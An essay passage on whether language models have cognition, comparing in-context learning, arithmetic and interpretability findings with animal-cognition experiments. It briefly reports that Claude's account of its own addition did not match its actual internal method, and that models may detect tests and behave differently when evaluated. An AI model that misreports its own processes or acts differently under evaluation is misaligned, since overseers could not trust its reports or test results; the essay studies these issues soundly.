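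The sensorimotor, viability and biogenic definitions all exclude the chatbots that most people use. An AI agent has several of the capacities in the basal cognition toolkit, such as memory, decision-making and communication, but it does not meet the biogenic definition because these capacities do not serve any needs of its own.

Definitions based on representation are much more favourable to AI systems. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but accept that it is hard to exclude them from thinking if thinking consists of drawing inferences from internal states that represent the world. In their example, someone reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference, and the person has also only read about the rain. Adams would still ask whether the model's representations have non-derived content, which the table leaves open. Barandiaran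 and Almendros think the representations lack it, because the meaning of a model's text comes from the people who wrote the training data.

The search definition also includes most of these systems, but their scores depend heavily on which random search the observer compares them with. Suppose a chatbot names the capital of France at its first attempt. Someone typing five letters at random would need 26⁵ attempts on average, or about 12 million, to produce "Paris". If every attempt counts equally, Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula gives the chatbot a score of log₁₀ 12,000,000, or about 7.1. But someone picking at random from a list of 200 capitals would need only 200 attempts on average, so the same answer would score 2.3, the same as the amoeba.

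### Whether in-context learning counts

Learning depends on past events, but for a chatbot it is unclear which events count as past. The model's input at each step includes the whole exchange, so if we are judging the model, any worked examples in the conversation are part of the present stimulus. The model responds differently only because its input is different, just as Physarum responds differently to sugar and to light. If we are judging the conversation, the examples are past events, and they can lead the chatbot to correctly answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong.

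de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, uses a mathematical definition that does not depend on where a learner stores anything. A learner has learned a task if

probability (error on new examples ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε (epsilon) is the error we are willing to tolerate and δ (delta) is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95 per cent chance of getting 90 per cent or more of the new examples right. The condition must also hold when the new examples come from a different distribution than the ones the learner has seen. In-context learning has the right form to fit this definition, so the remaining question is how well models meet the condition.

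De Wynter gave four language models nine tasks, such as recognising whether one string of symbols is the reverse of another and checking a route through a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 worked examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Accuracy usually improved with more examples and was highest, on average, with 50 to 100. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy when there were few examples but made little difference once there were enough, so the models must have been getting information from the examples.

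The learning was uneven across tasks. The best average accuracy was 94 per cent for finding a particular pattern in a string, but only 61 per cent for recognising reversed strings and 63 per cent for checking a route through a maze, where guessing would score about 50. Accuracy also fell as the test examples became less like the ones in the prompt. It fell most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, although that method otherwise often gave the best results. De Wynter concluded from these findings that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one.

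The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the study excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, which de Wynter expected to do better. The standard is also strict, since learning theorists usually test a learner on examples from the same distribution as its training examples. Poor performance on unfamiliar examples shows only that learning is narrow. Bumblebees that had watched another bee pull a string failed when the string came out from a different side of the table, but few people would say that they had learned nothing.

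Another objection is that the examples may only select among abilities the model already has. Given "gato, cat; perro, dog", a model may just be recognising a translation task it learned during training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model can pick up tasks efficiently from examples if its training data was a mixture of such tasks, and they concluded that this is more about identifying the task than learning it. Experiments with the small model GPT-2 in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* fit this view. Given examples of unfamiliar mathematical functions, the model behaved as if it were adjusting a function of a kind it had encountered in training. But Niu et al. (2025) found in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text, though it does not amount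 to an independent symbolic algorithm.

Identifying a task is sometimes hard to distinguish from learning one. A honeybee that links an odour with sugar after a few trials relies on neural circuits that evolved to form such associations. If learning could not depend on earlier preparation, much of what bees do would not count as learning.

Tasks that require new information better test whether a model can do more than recognise something familiar. *From Context to Skills* (2026) calls this ability context learning and distinguishes it from picking up simple patterns from demonstrations. *CL-bench* (2026) measures it with 1,899 tasks, each needing knowledge that the context supplies and the model should not already have, such as an unfamiliar system of rules. GPT-5.1, the best model tested by February 2026, solved 23.7 per cent of them. The model was unreliable, but the tasks it did solve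 required more than recognising a familiar task. *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds images, distinguishes between finding the relevant information, applying it, and learning new knowledge from it, which a single score would combine.

Someone could still object that a model following a rulebook in its context is reading rather than learning, since it cannot apply the rules once the rulebook is gone. *Nested Learning* (2025) avoids this objection by defining in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to a given context and learn from it. Jennings accepted a change in Stentor as learning even though he thought it lasted only a very short time, so anyone who agrees with him cannot reject in-context learning just because it is brief. They can reject it because the record is outside the model, but then they should say only that the model has not learned and leave open whether the conversation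 has.

### Having nothing at stake

One objection is that even a perfect learner might not care whether it was right. Barandiaran and Almendros develop this objection through three conditions for being an agent. The system must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, this activity must make some things good or bad for it, and the system must be the source of its own behaviour. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient does not meet the third condition, because the movement is good for the patient but is not the patient's action.

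A language model does not build or repair the hardware it runs on. Developers choose the error that training reduces, and the model starts only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that memory and tools bring an agent closer to meeting the third condition, because its own earlier outputs can guide what it does next, but they hold that it still does not meet the first two.

Barandiaran and Almendros cite as evidence that models have no standards of their own the fact that a model often recognises its mistakes only when someone asks about them. This evidence is dated because, as they note, developers now build self-checking into many models. However, checks that serve the developers' goals would not meet Barandiaran and Almendros's second condition.

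Solé and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by placing natural and artificial systems on a map with three dimensions: computational complexity, interaction with other agents, and agency. Animals are spread widely along the agency dimension, while artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues define agency by how much a system's choices affect its own survival:

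J(π) = expected total of V from now until time T

agency = |∂J ÷ ∂π|

Here V is how far the system is from falling apart, and π (pi) is its policy, the way it chooses actions. The second line measures how much J changes when the policy changes. Suppose V is 1 while a bacterium is alive and 0 once it is dead. If the bacterium would live 10 hours on average by swimming at random and 30 hours by following sugar, switching to following sugar adds 20 hours. A chatbot's server runs for just as long whether the chatbot's answers are good or bad, so changing the chatbot's policy adds nothing.

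The empty region on the map is a limited finding, because Solé and colleagues place the systems by judgement instead of measuring them with the formula, and a definition based on survival will put most machines near the bottom. They also note that artificial systems can be copied, paused and restarted without loss, but this does not separate machines from all living things, since Physarum can be dried out and revived, or cut into clones.

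Survival also seems to be the wrong measure of cognition. A paralysed patient in intensive care may be able to do almost nothing to affect their chances of survival, yet still do arithmetic in their head. Conversely, an AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time would score well on the formula even if it could do only one simple job.

Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that something other than biological survival can be at stake. They describe a person as a network of habits, goals and plans that sustain one another. The patient's identity as a mathematician, for example, gives them a reason to get the sum right. This is a better account of the patient, but it also makes an AI system that qualifies easier to imagine. An AI agent's habits might shape the notes it keeps, which might in turn preserve those habits. Researchers would have to find out whether this pattern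 recovered from a disturbance by itself or only because the developers' instructions kept restoring it.

### "Just predicting the next token"

Some sceptics think no such investigation is necessary because a language model is only a next-token predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. A simple target can produce a complicated system if reaching it requires complicated abilities. They add that developers also train most current models with human feedback and other rewards, so many models have learned to do more than predict text.

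The comparison with evolution is inexact because our ancestors had to deal with a physical environment and compete for resources, which may have favoured cognition more than predicting text does. Hussain and colleagues accept this but think text prediction might still lead to cognition, because people write with aims in mind and a model that represents those aims should predict their writing better. To adapt an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), predicting "Socrates is mortal" after the two premises that imply it is both next-token prediction and a small exercise in logic.

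Grzankowski and colleagues also question whether the two descriptions compete. A biologist can explain someone's movements by the firing of neurons without denying that the person wanted a drink. Describing a model as multiplying matrices or predicting tokens also doesn't help us predict which problems it will solve, because the description is equally true whether the model produces a correct proof or nonsense.

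A sceptic could strengthen the argument by claiming that token prediction explains everything a model does, leaving nothing for beliefs or understanding to explain. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object that nobody has shown this. A sceptic who counts understanding a question among the things a model does has conceded that the model understands, and one who excludes it has assumed the conclusion.

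These replies are effective against the word "just", but they do not show that any model is cognitive. Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case, and they exclude more detailed objections from their criticism, such as the argument that a system can handle the forms of words without grasping their meanings. The replies also do not answer Barandiaran and Almendros's objection, which is about what the system is, not how simple its training target was.

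### From cautious attribution to the whole hog

Grzankowski and colleagues do offer a positive case, though a modest one. They compare a chatbot to a pen friend whom we have never met. If the letters are coherent and informed, we reasonably assume that the writer has a mind until we find evidence against it. They think we may likewise attribute mental states to language models, provided that the states are undemanding ones such as knowledge, beliefs and desires. (They are more cautious about consciousness.)

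An undemanding definition of belief might require only an internal state that represents something as true and combines with desires to produce behaviour. Human beliefs may involve more, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts them. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the objection that attributing beliefs to models would then be trivial, because it would only mean that models fit a definition chosen to suit them. They answer that the definition picks out a real kind of mental state, even if it leaves out part of what humans have.

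The usefulness of saying that an AI model has a belief depends on what else the label lets us predict. If a model believes that a meeting is on Tuesday, it should warn the user about another appointment that day, set the reminder for the right time, and stop doing both after learning that the meeting has moved. "Belief" would be a useful name for an internal state that caused all of these responses, but would add little if each had a separate cause.

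Grzankowski and colleagues also treat people's readiness to attribute minds to chatbots as evidence, though further findings could defeat it. This seems weaker than the rest of their case, because people are much readier to see a mind in something that talks than in a pea seedling that takes days to reach a fork. Counting that readiness as evidence favours chatbots over plants partly because chatbots resemble us.

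Cappelen and Dever go much further. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which discusses their "Whole Hog Thesis", they consider ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and then assume that mental states come in networks. Something that understands and answers a question presumably has beliefs about the answer, and perhaps an aim in giving it. They conclude from these connections that ChatGPT has a complete set of cognitive abilities, though they leave consciousness aside.

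They also examine eight things that a model supposedly lacks, including a body, internal representations, non-derived content and wellbeing. For each one, they argue that a model either has it or does not need it for cognition, often by comparing the model with people whose abilities differ. For example, a rule that cognition requires movement would exclude someone who was completely paralysed. This is a fair challenge to each condition taken separately, but a language model might lack several of these features at once, while a paralysed person still has most of them.

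Critics can also dispute the starting point, agreeing that ChatGPT gave the right answer but denying that anyone observed it understanding the question. Cappelen and Dever argue that statements such as "ChatGPT understood the question" are not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. Figdor takes a similar view of biologists who say that plants decide. But even if people mean these statements literally, the statements may be false.

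Inferring all the other abilities from one is riskier still. Honeybees with silenced mushroom bodies could still learn simple associations but not combinations. If a brain can lose one ability and keep another, we should expect that machines can also have some abilities without others. Under Lee's piecemeal approach, we would examine understanding, belief and desire separately, and a model could turn out to have the first two without the third.

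### No common ancestor

Supporters of basal cognition can appeal to common descent when they compare bees with bacteria, but a language model shares no ancestor with any cell. If Figdor is right that cognitive functions evolve along with particular biological structures, it will be even harder to justify using the names of those functions for machines.

Common descent cannot be used to argue that AI systems have cognition, because they share no ancestor with living things. But this is not evidence that they lack cognition, just as aeroplanes can fly even though they did not evolve.

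Language models share no common ancestor with people, but they learn from human writing. Hussain and colleagues cite evidence that this training can make a model's internal representations more like those in human brains, which gives us a reason to expect some similarity. But a model may also behave like a human because it is reproducing what people wrote. A language model that suggests standing on a box may well have read about Köhler's chimpanzees, an explanation that isn't available for a bumblebee that moves a ball under a flower. Human-like behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of problem-solving in a model than in a bee, unless the problem is unlike anything in the model's training text.

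### Whether requiring life is a bias

Hussain and colleagues criticise people who define cognition as something only humans have. The definition is consistent, but it would have kept researchers from learning much of what they now know from applying psychological concepts to other animals. A definition that only living things can meet may repeat the mistake with a larger group. If it excludes a chatbot simply because the chatbot is not alive, we learn nothing new about the chatbot.

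But a criterion is not biased merely because one group does better on it. An employer who accepts only applicants under 40 discriminates by age. An employer who requires applicants to lift 30 kilograms may also hire mostly younger people, but an older applicant can pass the test. The requirement is fair if the job involves heavy lifting.

Van Duijn and colleagues require a cognitive system to have a metabolism, so a robot without one would not qualify even if it coordinated sensing and movement as well as any animal. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions describe what a system has to do without specifying what it is made of, so a machine that maintained itself and developed its own goals could meet them.

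We still need to show that cognition requires self-maintenance, and the best argument for this is about error. Something that maintains itself can be wrong by its own standards. A bacterium that swims toward poison, for example, damages itself whatever anyone thinks, whereas a thermostat can be wrong only by our standards. If cognition requires representations that can be wrong, and being wrong requires having something at stake, then cognition requires self-maintenance.

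One reply is that training gives a model standards too. Evolution shaped the bacterium's responses without its having any say, much as training shapes a model's. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that the bacterium also keeps itself going now, whereas the model's training target has no effect on whether the model continues to exist. This difference is real, but it is not clear why it should matter to error. Suppose an agent records a meeting on the wrong day, then books a room and invites people for that day. The mistake explains the booking and the invitations, and it would have the same effects if the agent also had to keep itself running.

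Researchers could investigate the question by building systems that separate life from self-maintenance. Solé and colleagues describe robots controlled by neurons grown in a dish. The neurons are alive, but experimenters feed them and choose what the robot does. An engineer could also build two robots with the same learning system and have only one of them find its own power and replace its own worn parts. If that robot became better at tasks unrelated to its upkeep, such as remembering where objects were or finding a new route, self-maintenance would seem to contribute to cognition. If it became better only at looking after itself, self-maintenance would be a good criterion for agency, but we would have less reason to use it as a criterion for cognition.

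## Applying the experimental lessons to AI systems

Suppose an experimenter gives a language model 20 pairs of words, each followed by "yes" or "no". The answer is "yes" when the first word comes earlier in the alphabet, as in "maple, river", but the experimenter never states this. The model then judges 200 new pairs and gets 90 per cent of them right. The experimenter announces: "This model learned a new rule from examples in its prompt." (This experiment and all its scores are invented.)

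Someone who accepts in-context learning as a kind of learning can still doubt that this score is evidence of it. The model may have acquired the rule before the test, or it may have followed a different one. Psychologists who study animals have dealt with such doubts for more than a century, and much of what they worked out applies to language models too.

### Failures with incidental causes

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, which is the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. For example, a student with a fever may fail an exam in a subject they know well. The usual warning about language models is against treating them as more human than they are. Philosophers have also described two errors that come from anthropocentric bias, which takes human performance or human mechanisms as the standard.

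The first error, auxiliary oversight, is to conclude that a model lacks a capacity when something incidental caused it to fail. If the model answered "Yes, because maple comes first" and the marking program accepted only a single word, the model would score zero on pairs it had judged correctly. The second error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because people do not use it. If the model turned letters into numbers and subtracted them, a critic might say that it was not really putting words in order.

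Research on animals has many examples of the first error. Voudouris and colleagues describe a test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container out of the dog's sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, so researchers concluded that dogs could not track it. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and other tasks suggest that dogs do have object permanence. A test designed for one kind of mind may suit another badly. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) questions the assumption that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks meant for humans.

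Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example from AI. Early chatbots often got long sums wrong, which seemed to show that they could not reason about quantities. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) traced many of these errors to how the models divided numbers into tokens. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which split a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left. Adding commas to the number makes the groups start from the right, as the table shows for one sum.

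| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Without commas, the last group of each number has one digit and the last group of the sum has two, so the columns don't line up. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

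Singh and Strouse ran controls to test other explanations for why commas helped. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well, so the benefit probably did not depend on numbers with commas being common in ordinary text. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, and neither did extra spaces, so the extra steps of computation that longer text gives the model probably do not explain the benefit either. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 was right only 8 per cent of the time without commas. In its wrong answers the first three digits were almost always correct and the fourth was wrong, a regularity that mere guessing would not produce.

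If the question is whether to trust a model with a sum, it is fair to treat the tokenizer as part of the system, as poor eyesight is part of a bee, and to count a failure caused by the tokenizer as the model's own. But Singh and Strouse also found that when the model first rewrote the problem with commas, it did nearly as well as if the commas had been there from the start. It could therefore do the addition and even remove the obstacle, but it did not remove the obstacle unless the prompt showed it how.

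Tokenization does not fully explain models' arithmetic errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of random numbers to add, with up to 100 digits and 100 pairs of each length. All the models got worse as the numbers grew longer, unless they could run code. GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes from the left, did better when the length was a multiple of three, which is consistent with incomplete groups causing errors. But the Gemini models, which appear to treat each digit as a separate token, still often added the numbers with one shifted a place to the side.

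Some newer models do much better. In June 2026 an informal check called *LLM Mental Math* tested 67 models on seven multiplications, five times each. The hardest multiplied two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. But later models may have acquired an ability that the models of 2023 lacked, so these scores do not show that the earlier models could add. The experiment with commas is much better evidence about the earlier models, because it changed the format of the question while using the same model.

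### Successes with incidental causes

Clever Hans was a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to solve sums by tapping his hoof. He was responding to subtle cues in his owner's body language, which the owner gave without realising it. An experimenter can also give a language model cues by accident. If the answers in the word-pair experiment always alternated between "yes" and "no", a model could score 100 per cent by alternating too.

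Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to neural networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people do. Changes too small for a person to notice can make these networks fail, because they rely mostly on surface features such as texture. Voudouris and colleagues call this recognition brittle and unlike ours. Only the brittleness counts against the networks. If relying on texture worked in all conditions, it would be mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss it because people rely more on shape.

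Experiments on organisms suggest four further tests of the claim about word pairs. The table gives two invented scores for each test, one that would support the claim and one that would count against it.

| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it | What the second score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pairs, with no examples | 50% | 88% | The model guesses the rule without help |
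| Examples with shuffled answers | 52% | 86% | The examples only show what kind of answer to give |
| Pairs in which another cue contradicts the rule | 87% | 12% | The model follows the other cue |
| A very simple program, on the original pairs | 75% | 94% | The original pairs were too easy |

The model might score above 50 per cent even without examples. A person asked to say yes or no to "maple, river" might guess that alphabetical order matters, and a model trained on human writing might make the same guess. If it scored 88 per cent without examples and 90 per cent with them, the difference could easily be luck with only 200 pairs, so it would not be evidence of learning.

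A large change from the baseline is not enough to show learning either. Suppose the model tended to answer "no" to pairs in alphabetical order, and so scored 10 per cent without examples but 50 per cent with them. The examples might only have disrupted that tendency, just as the breeze may only have disrupted the pea seedlings' growth toward the side where light last appeared.

Shuffling the answers serves the same purpose as the unpaired group that would rule out sensitization in Stentor. The model gets the same 20 pairs and the same number of yeses and noes, but the answers no longer go with the right pairs. If it still scored 86 per cent, the connection between pairs and answers could not have helped it. The model might have learned from the examples only to give a one-word answer.

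A low score after shuffling is harder to interpret, because contradictory examples might confuse a model that already favoured the right rule. Reversing all the answers avoids this problem. If the model then answered "no" to pairs in alphabetical order and "yes" to the rest, it would score about 10 per cent by the original rule, whereas confusion would only bring the score down to about 50 per cent. The pea experiment had a similar safeguard, since the fan and the light were in opposite arms for one group.

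The next danger is a cue that varies with the rule, as the length of the edges varied with the number of shapes on the bees' cards. If the first word were also shorter in every "yes" pair, a model that compared lengths would do as well as one that compared letters. The experimenter can tell the two strategies apart with pairs such as "butterfly, cat", which is in alphabetical order but has the longer word first. A score of 12 per cent on such pairs would mean that the model had followed word length 88 per cent of the time.

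Such a model would still have learned a rule from its examples, but not the one announced. The examples fitted both rules equally well. To find out whether the model could learn the alphabetical rule, the experimenter would have to give it new examples in which length and order were unrelated.

The last test is to write the simplest program that might do well. Consider a program that looks only at the first word and answers "yes" if it begins with a letter from A to M. Suppose first letters are spread evenly over the alphabet. Half the time the two words begin in different halves of the alphabet, and the program is right. The rest of the time they begin in the same half, and the program is right about half the time. Its expected score is therefore

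1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

A model that scored 76 per cent might be doing only this, without comparing the words at all. The invented score of 90 per cent is better evidence, but its value depends on how the experimenter chose the pairs. If every first word began with one of the first three or last three letters of the alphabet, the same program would score about 94 per cent. A good score from the program would show that the test could not distinguish it from the model. It would not prove that the model worked the same way, just as four artificial neurons do not prove how a bee counts.

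All 200 answers also depend on the same 20 examples, which may be unusually helpful or misleading. Ten sets of examples with 20 test pairs each would be more informative than one set with 200. Even then, success with this rule and this kind of material would not show that the model can learn rules in general.

### Right once and right every time

These tests would show what the model tends to do, but not whether it does the same thing every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure that consistency, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word is in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*,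 three of the four vary the wording, objects or layout of the first.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency across repeated tries and variations, the same models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent, with an average of 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

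Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the capability or because they do not use it consistently. Each of the top five gave at least one right answer in every family, so for these models a complete lack of the capability is rarely the explanation. But one right answer is a lenient standard. A model that guessed the number of mugs from five possibilities would be right at least once in four tries with a probability of

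1 − (4/5)⁴ ≈ 0.59

A lucky guess is much less likely for the neon sign, where the model has to list several colours in order.

The fall from about 97 to 86 per cent sounds like a hidden weakness, but much of it is what we should expect from a stricter standard. If a model gets each question right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are scattered at random, its chance of getting all four questions in a family right is

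0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

A score like this can also arise with no randomness at all. Suppose the model always gets the same 3 per cent of questions wrong, and no two of them belong to the same family. Then 12 per cent of families contain such a question, and the model gets 88 per cent of families right. This model would have a narrower competence than it seems to, whereas one that slips at random can answer all the questions. An experimenter has to repeat exactly the same question many times to tell the two apart.

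The word-pair model's errors could be informative in the same way. It got 20 of the 200 pairs wrong, and that score of 90 per cent fits at least two explanations. If the errors were scattered across all kinds of pairs and changed from one run to the next, the model probably has the rule but applies it unreliably. If instead 40 of the pairs had two words with the same first letter, like "maple, mist", and all 20 errors were among them, the model would have been right on half of those pairs and on all the others. It would then seem to have learned to compare first letters, but not how to handle pairs in which they match.

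Bie and colleagues found something close to random slips in long addition. The models often went wrong at columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, where it is easy to carry a one by mistake or to forget to. If p is the chance of a slip at each such column and n is the number of them, then

chance of a correct sum = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns are of this kind. If p is 0.02, a 20-digit sum has about four of them and is correct 92 per cent of the time, while a 75-digit sum has about 15 and is correct 74 per cent of the time. The formula fitted some models better than others, and it does not account for errors from misaligned numbers. But it shows that a system could handle each difficult column correctly 98 per cent of the time and still get a quarter of its long sums wrong, and we would not conclude from such a record that a person could not add.

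Inconsistency is weak evidence against competence, and experimenters already accept this for animals. Researchers say a honeybee has learned a rule if it follows the rule in 75 per cent of its choices, although such a bee would make four correct choices in a row only about a third of the time. If we denied that a language model had a capacity because it was right only 97 per cent of the time, we would by the same standard have to deny almost everything that researchers have claimed for bees.

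The scores are also a poor measure of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a panel of five had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives the exam far more questions that models get wrong than a random sample of easy questions would have.

### Addition inside Claude

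It is hard to make the second error, dismissing a strategy because it is not ours, when nobody knows what the strategy is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers identified some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to answer simple questions, such as 36 + 59.

The researchers found that the model worked along two paths at once, rather than recalling a memorised answer or using the method children learn at school (adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1). One path estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, 5, from the fact that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two results gave 95.

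When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Its explanation was therefore not evidence of how it had added the numbers. People are also often wrong about how they do things, but they are usually right when they say they carried the 1.

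Other models use a different method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by something like turning a clock hand, as when we work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

A method should count as real addition if it gives the right sum, for the right reason, for numbers the system has not met together before. Claude's method does well on this test. The part of the model that deals with numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the model read a table of astronomical observations and had to predict when a measurement would end. The measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the answer was minute 45. In another text, researchers replaced this part's activity with that of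 the part for two numbers ending in 9, and the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. A memorised list of sums would not explain these results.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding may still have limits that the school method lacks. Someone who can carry can in principle add numbers of any length, but it is not obvious how a rough estimate and a last digit would give the middle digits of a 20-digit sum. This is a better reason for doubt than the method's unfamiliarity, because it predicts which sums the model will get wrong. There is good evidence that the model can add two-digit numbers in its own way, but a claim about longer numbers would need separate evidence.

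For the word pairs, the experimenter should therefore not rely on asking the model what rule it used. If it replied that it had checked the alphabetical order, it might be describing what a person would have done. A better test would be to look for an internal state that depends on the order of the words, and then change it. Finding such a state would prove little by itself, because it is easy to find patterns inside a large network that have no effect on its output. If changing the state turned "yes" into "no", the model was using it.

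### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Language models are trained on human writing, which includes descriptions of learning and reasoning and of the tests psychologists use to detect them. Unlike a bee, a model may therefore have been trained on a test and its answers before an experimenter gives it that test.

Tests of learning give better evidence when they use new material. Kelly and colleagues wrote their own questions and made only about a fifth of them public, so that the rest would be less likely to end up in training data. In the word-pair experiment, the experimenter could replace the alphabet with an invented letter order that appears only in the examples. The model would need many more than 20 examples to work out the order, but it could not have read the answer beforehand, so a good score would be much stronger evidence that it had learned something new.

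Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. A pea seedling grows the same way whether or not it is in an experiment, but a model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like an exam, such as twenty tidy examples followed by a question. To check for this, the experimenter could put the same examples into an ordinary request, for instance from an office worker who has been sorting pairs of files and wants help with the rest. If the model's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the first result would have depended on the format. It would then be wrong to say that the model could not learn the rule, but also wrong to expect it to do so in everyday use.

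In other ways, models are much easier to study than organisms. Each pea seedling could make only one choice, and the controls had to be other seedlings, which might have differed in unnoticed ways. An experimenter can start the same model twice from the same state, once with examples and once without, so that nothing else differs. The model does not grow, tire or get hungry between trials, so several alternative explanations that complicated the work on Mimosa and Stentor do not apply. Running all four tests on the word pairs might take an afternoon.

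A thousand runs of one model share the same weights and quirks, so they lack the individual variation found in a thousand bees. They can show very precisely what that model does, but very little about language models in general or even about its next version. To generalise, an experimenter needs models with different training, and there are far fewer of those than there are bees.

Researchers can read every internal value in a language model and change any of them exactly. Biologists can't do this with an organism. When Devaud and colleagues numbed a bee's mushroom bodies, for example, they silenced many neurons at once. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that the model first represented Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

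The numbers are hard to understand even when all of them are available. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be an artifact of the method. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The word-pair prompt is about that long, so the experimenter could reasonably try tracing it, starting with a pair such as "maple, mist", where a model that compares only first letters would have no basis for an answer.
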